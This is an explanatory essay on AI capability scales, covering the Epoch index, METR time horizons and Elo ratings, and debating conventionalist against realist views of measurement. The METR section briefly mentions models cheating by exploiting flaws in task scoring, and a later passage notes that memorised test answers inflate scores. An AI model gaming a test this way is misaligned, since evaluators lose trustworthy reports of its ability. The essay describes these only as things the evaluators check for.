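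Artificial Analysis now also allows for unreliable judges, using Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley–Terry. If one submission should beat another 80% of the time, but the judge picks the wrong side in one comparison out of ten, it will win only 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and a plain Bradley–Terry fit would underestimate the gap between the two. The firm reports that the correction shifted the ratings but largely preserved the order.

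An Elo rating has no maximum, so it cannot be averaged directly with percentages. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1,812 when version 5 came out. That rating converts to 65.6%, which contributes 9.8 of the 15 index points available for the test. If the divisor were 1,000 instead, each Elo point between the floor and the ceiling would add twice as much to the index. Artificial Analysis says it may change these reference values as models improve.

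### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In an Elo rating, models compete with one another. The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index is close to the Elo formula, but a benchmark takes the place of the opponent:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, *x* is zero and the expected score is 50%. A model with capability far above the difficulty should score close to 100%, and one with capability far below it should score close to 0%.

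The slope determines how quickly the score rises between these extremes. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the published scale:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

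ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. On each benchmark, a given increase in index points multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, whatever its starting score. The equation therefore determines which differences in the index count as equal, and a different curve would space the models differently.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete grid. The fit works because different benchmarks were run on some of the same models. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a good result on it counts for more. A model tested only on hard benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as one tested only on easy benchmarks. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues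 dropped every model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues began with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted the values by computer to make the squared differences between actual and predicted scores as small as possible. CODATA uses the same principle for physical constants. The fit also includes a small penalty for large values, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. The method is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, because almost every model fails them and the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of these difficulties are probably too high.

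However many scores they collected, the data could not have fixed the zero or the unit. Take a model with a capability of 2.65 and a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3. The equation gives σ(3 × 0.65), or about 88%. Adding 100 to both numbers leaves the difference at 0.65:

α((*C* + 100) − (*D* + 100)) = α(*C* − *D*)

Multiplying capability and difficulty by 10 makes the difference 6.5, but dividing the slope by 10 cancels this out:

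(α/10)(10*C* − 10*D*) = α(*C* − *D*)

The expected score is 88% every time. The versions also give identical expected scores for every other model and benchmark, so no result could favour one version over another. Even a negative multiplier would leave the predictions unchanged, although it would put the best models at the bottom of the scale and give every benchmark a negative slope.

Ho and colleagues removed this freedom by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Fixing the slope settles the stretch, including its direction, and fixing the difficulty settles the shift. The equation then predicts a WinoGrande score of 50% for a model with a capability of 0, and 73% for a model with a capability of 1. WinoGrande is an odd reference point for current models, since the predicted score for GPT-5, at 2.65, is already about 93%.

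Ho and colleagues concede that a capability score of about 2.6 is hard to interpret by itself. They suggest, among other things, using the distance between two familiar models as a unit. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. Ho and colleagues also concede that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and say that they assumed it could for simplicity.

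The published index keeps the equation but not the anchor or the method of fitting. Epoch uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope in place of one best value, and which allow for some benchmarks being noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. During the fit, Epoch makes the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes average 1 (a geometric average). These are provisional conventions that let the computer settle on an answer. Epoch then converts every plausible set of values to the public scale:

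index score = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*ₛ) / (*C*₅ − *C*ₛ)

*C*ₛ and *C*₅ are the capabilities of the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The new scale agrees fairly well with the old one. Converting the paper's figures for o3 gave a score of about 146.7, and Epoch AI lists o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

The intervals are wide for models with few useful scores. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72. GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, scores 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8.

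Claude Fable 5 had the top score after its release in June 2026, at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. In November, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

Epoch chooses the benchmarks, but the influence of each one depends on its estimated slope, difficulty and noise, whereas Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand. Epoch fits all the benchmarks and models together, so a new benchmark can slightly change the scores of models that never took it. Epoch's *Overview* reported 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and there are now 59. Benchmark scores must be between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out those that report Elo ratings. It has said that it may revisit the two anchors.

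### METR's time horizons

Epoch infers how hard a test is from the models' results. METR uses the time people need to complete a task, which it can measure before any model attempts it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. A model's horizon is expressed in human working time, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times less.

METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR thinks most of its times overstate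 how long an expert who already knows the project would need, because the people it hires are new to each task.

METR mostly relies on estimates of how long its longest tasks take humans. When it expanded its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR then gives each model six attempts at every task, with tools and a limit on time and computation. Staff check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and for runs that failed because the limit was too tight. After that, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. With *t* for the human time, it can be written as

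P(success) = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

This is the same S-shaped curve. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve then predicts a 26% success rate on tasks that take people eight hours. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

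The threshold can affect which model ranks higher, since each model has its own β and two curves can cross. xAI's Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 shared the previous record at 80%, with 20 minutes, so Grok 4's 80% horizon must have been shorter.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

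Recent models have become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Two months later, in May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

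A model's time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and also on the treatment of human data and the settings used to fit the curve. The January enlargement of the task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in a curve-fitting setting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

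Unlike the other scales, METR's uses a familiar unit, hours of human work. This unit has a natural zero, and a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task. But METR's curve uses the logarithm of time, so it treats each doubling of task length as an equal increase in difficulty for the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* questions that assumption because 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models.

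### The choices side by side

| Score | Unit and zero | Differences that count as equal | Contents and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Runs from no correct answers to all correct; zero can move to chance, and 1 to human performance | Equal numbers of questions | Designers pick the questions and the marking rules; each question usually counts the same |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 0 to 100, taken over from the tests; a fixed formula converts Elo ratings | Equal weighted gains, whichever test they come from | The firm picks nine tests and sets their weights |
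| Elo and Bradley–Terry | One model gets a fixed rating; 400 points stand for odds of ten to one | Equal multiplications of the odds of winning | Evaluators pick the tasks, the judges and the competing models |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1 in the paper; Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published index | Equal multiplications of the odds of success on any one benchmark | Epoch picks the benchmarks; the statistical fit determines their influence |
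| METR time horizon | Hours of human work, at a success rate of 50% or 80% | Equal multiplications of human time, in the fitted curve | METR picks the tasks, mostly in software, and the people who set the times |

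## The conventionalist position: equal steps of capability are stipulated

Equal steps on Epoch's index are unequal when measured in METR's hours. Conventionalists hold that neither scale is right or wrong about this, because people have to decide what counts as an equal step before they can measure one. The argument was first made about thermometers, more than a century ago.

### Thermometers, clocks and rods

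Suppose someone fills one glass tube with mercury and another with linseed oil, marks the level of each in melting ice and in boiling water, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. The two thermometers have to agree at 0 and 100, but they disagree in between because the liquids do not expand in proportion to each other. In *Principles of the Theory of Heat* (1896), the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach noted that other substances produce the same kind of disagreement.

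We cannot choose a liquid for a thermometer by first finding out which one expands evenly. A liquid expands evenly if it grows by equal amounts over equal steps of temperature, and nobody can identify equal steps of temperature without first choosing a thermometer. The French physicists Dulong and Petit wrote in 1817 that glass departs greatly from uniform expansion. In *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, Mach asked by what criterion they could tell.

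Mach counted three conventions in a thermometer reading. People choose a property to measure (volume rather than, say, electrical resistance), a substance to measure it in, and a rule for turning volumes into numbers. Even with the same gas, different rules give different readings. The usual rule adds a degree each time the gas expands by the same amount. The English chemist John Dalton added ten degrees each time it expanded by the same factor, 1.0179. The usual rule puts the midpoint between freezing and boiling at 50 °C, while Dalton's puts it at about 46 °C. Mach saw "not the slightest objection" to Dalton's rule. He thought that physicists who looked for a "real" temperature behind the readings were chasing a Platonic ideal.

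Mach took only the numbering of thermal states to be conventional, including which gaps between states count as equal. The states themselves exist in nature, he wrote, and experience shows what order they come in. A definition of temperature can also fail. Water contracts as it warms from freezing to about 4 °C and then expands, so a water thermometer would give the same reading for two different thermal states.

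The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1913), in *The Measure of Time*, made a similar argument about clocks. Nobody can lay the hour from noon to one alongside the hour from two to three to see whether they match. Pendulums vary with temperature and air pressure, so astronomers corrected them by the rotation of the Earth. Many astronomers later thought that the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation, partly because the Moon seemed to be speeding up. They could conclude this only by relying on Newton's law of gravitation and the conservation of energy. In effect, they chose the definition of equal durations that made the laws of mechanics as simple as possible. Another definition would have made the laws more complicated but not false. Poincaré concluded that "there is not one way of measuring time more true than another", though one may be more convenient.

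In *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1957, first published in German in the 1920s), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined people on a flat plain where every measuring rod changes length as they carry it towards the middle. If heat were the cause, they could find out, because copper and wooden rods would expand by different amounts. But if a force affected all materials alike, including their bodies, and nothing shielded against it, they would get the same measurements as people using ordinary rods on a plain with a hill in the middle.

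Reichenbach argued that the question of whether two distances are "really equal" has no answer until people adopt a rule, such as that a rod keeps its length when moved. He called such a rule a coordinative definition because it connects a concept to a physical object. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)*, he thought that scientists compare physics, geometry and coordinative definitions together with observations, so they do not choose a geometry by convention alone.

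### Weak and strong versions

Nobody disputes that the choice between metres and feet is conventional. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that conventionalists go further and claim that some less trivial parts of measurement also rest on agreement. This agreement need not be explicit. DiSalle points out in *Conventionalism* that, for Poincaré, treating light rays as straight lines grew out of long and largely unexamined habit. Epoch's choice of an S-shaped curve is a bit like this, since the curve was already standard in test analysis.

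The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak and a strong version of conventionalism. On the weak version, people's choices about how to measure a quantity govern how they use the word for it. One of those choices could still be correct, and then the word refers to a property that exists whether or not anyone measures it. On the strong version, which is the only one that conflicts with realism, no fact makes one choice correct and the others incorrect.

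Weak and strong conventionalists can agree that Epoch's curve determines what a ten-point gain means. A weak conventionalist can also hold that Epoch may have picked the wrong curve, while a strong one thinks a curve can be inconvenient but not wrong. Both can accept that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2, just as Mach accepted that boiling water is hotter than ice.

The strong version is hard to establish. It is not enough to show that rival choices exist and that we can't decide between them on present evidence, because someone may later find evidence that lets us decide. Reichenbach's example of an undetectable force supports the strong version better, because he designed the example so that no measurement could reveal the force.

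### From a score to what people care about

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI can support claims about how much better one model is than another. A good y-axis for graphs of AI progress would be one where every unit represents the same amount of improvement.

Getting from a score to a capability takes two steps, first from the score to what the test measures, and then from there to what people care about. Both steps work for sprint times. A stopwatch measures running speed well, and speed over a short distance is more or less what people mean by "fast", so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. A stopwatch also measures a footballer's speed well, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. With agility or ball control, even the first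 step fails, because an agility test score need not be proportional to agility.

As long as the correlations in both links are positive, the higher scorer is probably better. A claim about how much better requires both links to be nearly lawlike, because a bend in either one will make some gaps look larger than they are and others smaller.

Benchmark scores usually fail at the second link. Nearly all the value of an autopilot may come from eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of errors. A model that achieves scientific breakthroughs in a few per cent of its attempts might already be transformative. Lewis concludes that a small gain in score can be a huge gain in capability, or the reverse, depending on the task and where in the range the gain falls.

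Elo ratings work better when people care about winning, as in chess, where being good is very nearly the same as beating other players. But a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, at odds of about a thousand to one, is not a thousand times better at coding. Lewis gives an example from hiring, in which Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, which gives her a much higher rating than Bob. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random, so their ratings will be close even though Alice is still 10% more productive.

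Lewis compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ. Classical IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by stipulation. Epoch's S-shaped curve plays the same role as the bell curve, and other curves can fit the data just as well. When Epoch's researchers tried a straight line with its ends cut off at 0 and 1, it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve.

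Lewis admits that changing the curve for every benchmark at once would mostly alter fine detail. He worries more about the assumption that the curve has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. If AI progress slowed just as designers began making benchmarks that separate models more finely, scores might keep rising at the old rate. Epoch's statistical model can distinguish this from steady progress only by relying on the assumption about shape. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but not show how far apart they are. The problem resembles Reichenbach's, in that a change in the measuring rods can hide a change in what they measure.

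Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. He suggests that this could account for some of the index's acceleration in 2024. But he calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the new benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case Epoch's method correctly allows for the difference.

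Evaluators could avoid the problem by assembling benchmarks that all had the same slope. The index would then have real equal steps, but they would be steps in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. In Lewis's view, these would not be equal steps of capability.

Time horizons have an advantage because an hour is a fixed unit. But the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. Psychologists often model completion times this way, and METR found that its own engineers finished some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the people it hired, though knowing the code must have helped. Lewis therefore suggests that the exponential growth of time horizons may reflect how people's completion times vary more than how AI is progressing. A model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes, so the same results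 that form a steep curve when measured in time horizons form a fairly straight line when measured by the share of tasks completed.

Lewis regards the choice between the two as a matter of interpretative taste, though he thinks the curve has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that update was a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Anyone who finds this absurd has to use a scale that isn't proportional to the horizon, and METR's data do not determine how far from proportional it should be.

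### Scores that mean only themselves

An evaluator could avoid both of Lewis's steps by making no claims beyond the test. On this view, a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond means only that the model scored 68% on that test under the stated conditions. This is operationalism, which the American physicist Percy Bridgman summed up in 1927: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman held that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses were strictly two concepts. He allowed people to use one word for both as long as the results agreed, but wanted them to check the agreement whenever they extended a concept to new cases. The same check would be sensible before applying a time horizon from software tasks to legal work.

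Operationalism has serious problems as a theory of what scores mean. It makes every procedure automatically reliable. If a model saw the answers to a mathematics test in training, most people would say that its score overstates its mathematical ability. An operationalist can't say this, because under operationalism the score is correct by definition.

Operationalism also multiplies concepts, as the philosopher Carl Hempel complained, and does not make clear what counts as part of an operation. Claude Opus 5.5 scores much lower on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort than at maximum effort. If changing the effort creates a new operation, the two scores measure different things, and perhaps rewording the prompt would create a third. Hempel also objected that operationalists could not define terms such as "soluble in water". A sugar lump is soluble even if it stays dry, and a model may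 be able to do a task that nobody has given it. Even Stevens, who promoted operationalism in psychology, accepted that new evidence could improve operational definitions.

### Error and accuracy

Most conventionalists do not reduce a quantity to a procedure, so they escape many of these objections. Realists also object that conventionalists have trouble explaining why scientists try to reduce measurement error and why newer methods are usually more accurate than older ones. For a realist, error is the difference between the measured value and the real one. If a quantity has no value apart from an agreed procedure, it is hard to see what the measured value could differ from, or why a new procedure should count as progress. Different procedures also tend to give similar results, and realists say this is because the procedures respond to the same facts.

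A conventionalist can treat ordinary errors as departures from the agreed standard. A pendulum that runs slow on a hot day is wrong by the standard of the Earth's rotation. METR's correction of its curve-fitting mistake fits this account too, because METR could find the mistake without knowing any model's true horizon.

Conventionalists find it harder to explain why people replace one standard with a better one. They have to say that the new standard is more convenient, though convenience can include many kinds of advantage. Mach preferred gas thermometers because they agree better with one another. Mercury expands only about seven times as much as glass, so the reading depends noticeably on the kind of glass around it. Gas expands 146 times as much as glass, so the container hardly affects the reading. Mach could count this as an improvement without supposing that gas came closer to the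 real temperature.

Tal finds such accounts inadequate. He argues that conventionalists neglected the detailed experiments behind the choice of air thermometers and saw sudden, arbitrary switches where standards had improved gradually. Mach's own account also has a gap. He admitted that temperature numbers turned out to do far more than order thermal states, and he attributed this to "several fortunate circumstances". A realist would say that it wasn't luck, because the spacing of the numbers matched something in nature. Ellis's *Conventionalism in Measurement Theory* describes how the conventionalist programme fell out of favour in the 1960s, when realists argued that it was unnecessary and other critics argued that its distinctions were unworkable, though Ellis thinks that something important was lost.

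The objection has less force against conventionalism about AI scores, because AI scores have no comparable record of success to explain. Epoch's index agrees fairly well with the logarithm of METR's horizon, but conventionalists say the facts don't determine whether to take the logarithm.

### Why Lewis stops short

Lewis considers giving up on capability and keeping only the scores and the formulas for converting one into another. Some scales would then be more useful than others, but none would be truer. He rejects this because his own argument depends on judgements about amounts. For example, he judges that scoring six out of ten on a maths test rather than four does not make someone 50% better at maths. If amounts were pure stipulation, that judgement would be a convention, but he thinks it is true. People can make such judgements without an exact definition, just as they know that the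 happiness of a childhood isn't proportional to the dollar value of the birthday presents, even if they don't know exactly what a happy childhood is.

A strong conventionalist could answer that the birthday-present definition is bad only because it departs from how people use the words, which is a fact about language. But people can also compare gaps, at least roughly. Lewis observes that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. It is harder to say whether the gap between China and Turkey is larger than the gap between Turkey and Norway. Judgements like these carry more information than an ordinal scale and less than an interval scale.

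There are limits on what anyone can stipulate about AI capability. Lewis accepts that capability is closer to proportional to Epoch's index than to the index raised to the power of 250. But ruling out absurd scales does not identify the right one, and claims about the speed of progress need a scale very close to it. His position is therefore compatible with realism, since there may be a correct spacing that nobody has found.

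Lewis allows that the field could eventually agree on a scale for AI capability, as physicists did for temperature, but he is not optimistic. The scales of different thermometers were only slightly distorted relative to one another, whereas AI progress is linear on some measures and exponential on others. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, and designers make new benchmarks with the current models in mind. In the meantime, he recommends asking narrower questions. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at the number of incidents and the price of insurance, without placing models on a capability scale.

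## The realist position: a capability is a disposition that a score may or may not detect

Lewis allows that a correct scale of capability could exist without anyone having found it. Realists hold that a model's capability is a fact about the model, and that the claim that a benchmark measures it is a hypothesis that needs evidence. Most current AI scores have little such evidence behind them.

### Why there might be a value to be right about

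Realists accept that units are conventional. *Realist Foundations of Measurement* (1972) compares asking whether Centigrade or Fahrenheit is the true scale to asking whether "one, two, three" or "eins, zwei, drei" are the true words for the first three numbers.

Realists and conventionalists disagree about the quantity itself. Realists argue that a measurement can be wrong only if there is a real value that it differs from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument from error to Byerly and Lazara, Swoyer, and Trout. In the case of Raymond Birge's average for the Planck constant, a realist can say that it was wrong all along, even though his six methods agreed, while a conventionalist has to say that it conflicted with a standard that physicists adopted later.

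Swoyer also argues from the regular patterns people find when they compare rods and lay them end to end. Swoyer explains these patterns by supposing that lengths themselves, including lengths that no object has, stand in relations such as "longer than" and "sum of". This would explain why numbers describe lengths so well.

Trout's example is an ammeter, which measures electric current. A current of a given size tends to turn the needle by a given angle, so the ammeter is reliable because a different current would have produced a different reading. Similarly, a benchmark is reliable only if a less capable model would have scored lower. A model that has memorised the answers would have got the same score with less ability, so its score is poor evidence of its ability.

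Realists also point to agreement between instruments. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of the Avogadro constant, the number of particles in a mole of any substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated it from the jittering of small particles suspended in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron with drops of oil, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by it. Other physicists used the glow of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. The jittering Perrin relied on was only a source of noise in Millikan's experiment. All these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement could not show that it does. But none of them assumed a value for the constant, and they gave similar results.

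Isaac concludes that such a value reflects a stable feature of the world, even if physicists later revise their theories about it. This realism is more modest than Byerly's, but it still sets a high standard for AI scores. Convergence in Isaac's sense requires different methods to arrive at the same value, so it is not enough for two benchmarks to rank models in the same order.

### Borsboom's causal condition

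Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, gave a realist definition of test validity. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. This holds regardless of the evidence, so a test could be valid before anyone has shown that it is, or invalid despite years of favourable studies. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some form of scientific realism is true.

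A score can correlate with something without measuring it. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom points out that if measurement were only correlation, everything would measure everything else to some extent. IQ scores may predict university grades, but they are not meant to measure them. Similarly, newer AI models tend to score higher, so benchmark scores correlate with release dates. But they do not measure release dates, because delaying a finished model's release by six months would not change its answers.

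The causal claim is also limited. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a statistical model of differences between people supports causal conclusions about those differences, but not about what happens within one person. Likewise, if a single quantity explains why GPT-5 outscores GPT-4 on many benchmarks, it doesn't follow that further training would raise all of one model's scores in the same pattern.

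### Capabilities as dispositions

Borsboom's first condition requires the attribute to exist, so a realist has to say what sort of attribute an AI capability is. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) say that it is a disposition, a stable feature defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if hit hard enough. The material of the glass and the force of the blow together cause the break. Fragility comes in degrees, and people can compare the fragility of two glasses even if they have never tested them in the same way.

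Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as a probability:

*p*(*v* | π, θ)

Here *v* is the behaviour, such as a correct answer, π is the demands of the task, and θ is the relevant properties of the system. To measure a capability, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the demands and records how often the system succeeds. (Propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, have the same form, with incentives in place of demands.) The result is a curve, or a surface if there are several demands. An evaluator can still take a single number from it, as an engineer might report the force at which a glass breaks.

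Their main illustration is arithmetic, where the behaviour is a correct final answer to a problem with several steps. They suggest that success might depend on the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. Anyone can work these out from the problem before a model attempts it. The evaluator then varies all three. Success might collapse beyond a certain number of steps, decline gradually as the numbers get longer, or depend on some combination of the number of steps and the length of the numbers.

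Voudouris and colleagues call this a toy illustration and report no data, so the success rates below are invented to show how the method differs from a benchmark average:

| Type of problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps, short numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Few steps, long numbers | 90% | 30% |
| Many steps, short numbers | 30% | 90% |
| Many steps, long numbers | 30% | 30% |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% |

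On a benchmark with equal numbers of each type of problem, the models tie. If the designer happened to leave out problems with many steps and short numbers, A would score 73% and B 53%, though neither model would have changed. The average also doesn't show that A struggles with extra steps and B with long numbers.

Voudouris and colleagues compare such an average to a homemade thermometer. Someone dips eight things into a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some tubes of unknown liquid that each have a single mark. The chocolate melts, one person flinches, and five of the eight things respond in all, so the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher number, but the number depends on which eight things were used and is no guide to temperatures outside the range they cover.

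Item response theory, which estimates difficulty as well as ability, does not solve this problem. In the invented results, the two middle types of problem both have an average success rate of 60%. A simple item response model would give them the same difficulty and give A and B the same ability, which loses the only difference between A and B. Voudouris and colleagues object that difficulty estimated this way means only that many systems failed. A designer can't learn from it why a problem is hard or how to write another one equally hard.

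They do not object to the statistics when a theory supports them. In one kind of memory test, people try to remember a list while other items distract them. Psychologists predict that the test will be harder if the distractors are the list items in a different order, and they can link the extra difficulty to particular mental processes. The statistical model then makes the theory more precise rather than replacing it.

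Voudouris and colleagues also object that adding or removing systems changes the estimates for all the others, even though a system's capability cannot depend on which others the evaluators tested. This objection is weaker. CODATA's estimate of one physical constant can change when a laboratory publishes a result about another, and nobody infers that the constant itself has changed. Shifts in the estimates are a serious problem only if they exceed the margins of error.

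Voudouris and colleagues warn that without a theory of what makes tasks hard, AI evaluation remains "a collection of conventions". They mean this as a criticism, because they think there is something the conventions could fail to detect. A strong conventionalist might accept the description and see nothing wrong with it.

METR's time horizon comes closer to what realists want than an average does, because the length of a task does not depend on how models perform on it. But the time a task takes humans may be the wrong measure of what it demands of a model. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, something other than length is causing many of the failures.

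### Michell's demand for evidence of quantity

A capability could exist and cause a model's scores even if the steps between its levels are not equal. The psychologist Joel Michell, a realist, thinks that psychologists have ignored this possibility. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004), he describes measurement as estimating the ratio between an amount of a quantity and a unit. Such ratios exist only if the levels of the attribute add up, as lengths of two metres and three metres make five. The levels of mathematical ability might be ordered but not add up in this way.

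In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), Michell accuses psychometricians, the specialists in psychological testing, of assuming that abilities are quantities and barely noticing the assumption. He partly blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals according to a rule, because it doesn't require anyone to ask whether the attribute is a quantity.

Some quantities are hard to test because two amounts of them can't be added together. The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus noted that adding tepid water to tepid water makes more water but not hotter water. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a method for such cases, called additive conjoint measurement. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas jointly affect its volume. An experimenter can test whether the two effects can be represented as a sum by observing which combinations give larger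 volumes. If they can, the experimenter can construct scales for temperature and pressure without already having a way to measure volume.

Perrier describes how a similar approach for AI could begin with judgements that one system is at least as capable as another on a set of tasks. The type of scale would then depend on which rules those judgements obey.

The Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, makes a claim that conjoint measurement can test. It is Epoch's equation with every slope set to 1:

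P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

If this is right, success rates must satisfy a series of "cancellation" conditions. Single cancellation requires every task to rank the models in the same order, and every model to find the same tasks harder. Double cancellation is more demanding, as these invented results show:

| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
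| Model B | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Model C | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The rankings are perfectly consistent, but no Rasch scale can produce these numbers:

- B does worse on the hard task (20%) than A does on the medium one (30%). B's lead over A in ability must therefore be smaller than the gap in difficulty between those tasks.
- C does worse on the medium task (60%) than B does on the easy one (70%), so C's lead over B must be smaller than the gap between the medium and easy tasks.
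- Adding these together, C's lead over A must be smaller than the gap between the hard and easy tasks. C should therefore do worse on the hard task than A does on the easy one, but C gets 50% and A gets 40%.

Replacing the S-shaped curve with another rising curve would not help, because the argument depends only on which success rates are higher. With real data, an evaluator would also have to allow for chance. Results like these would support a ranking of the three models, but not an interval scale based on differences between ability and difficulty.

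Michell explains that the informative comparisons are between a more able test-taker on a harder item and a less able one on an easier item. Other comparisons follow from order alone. Double cancellation is only one of many such conditions, and Michell wrote in 2008 that researchers had worked out the necessary tests only for double and triple cancellation.

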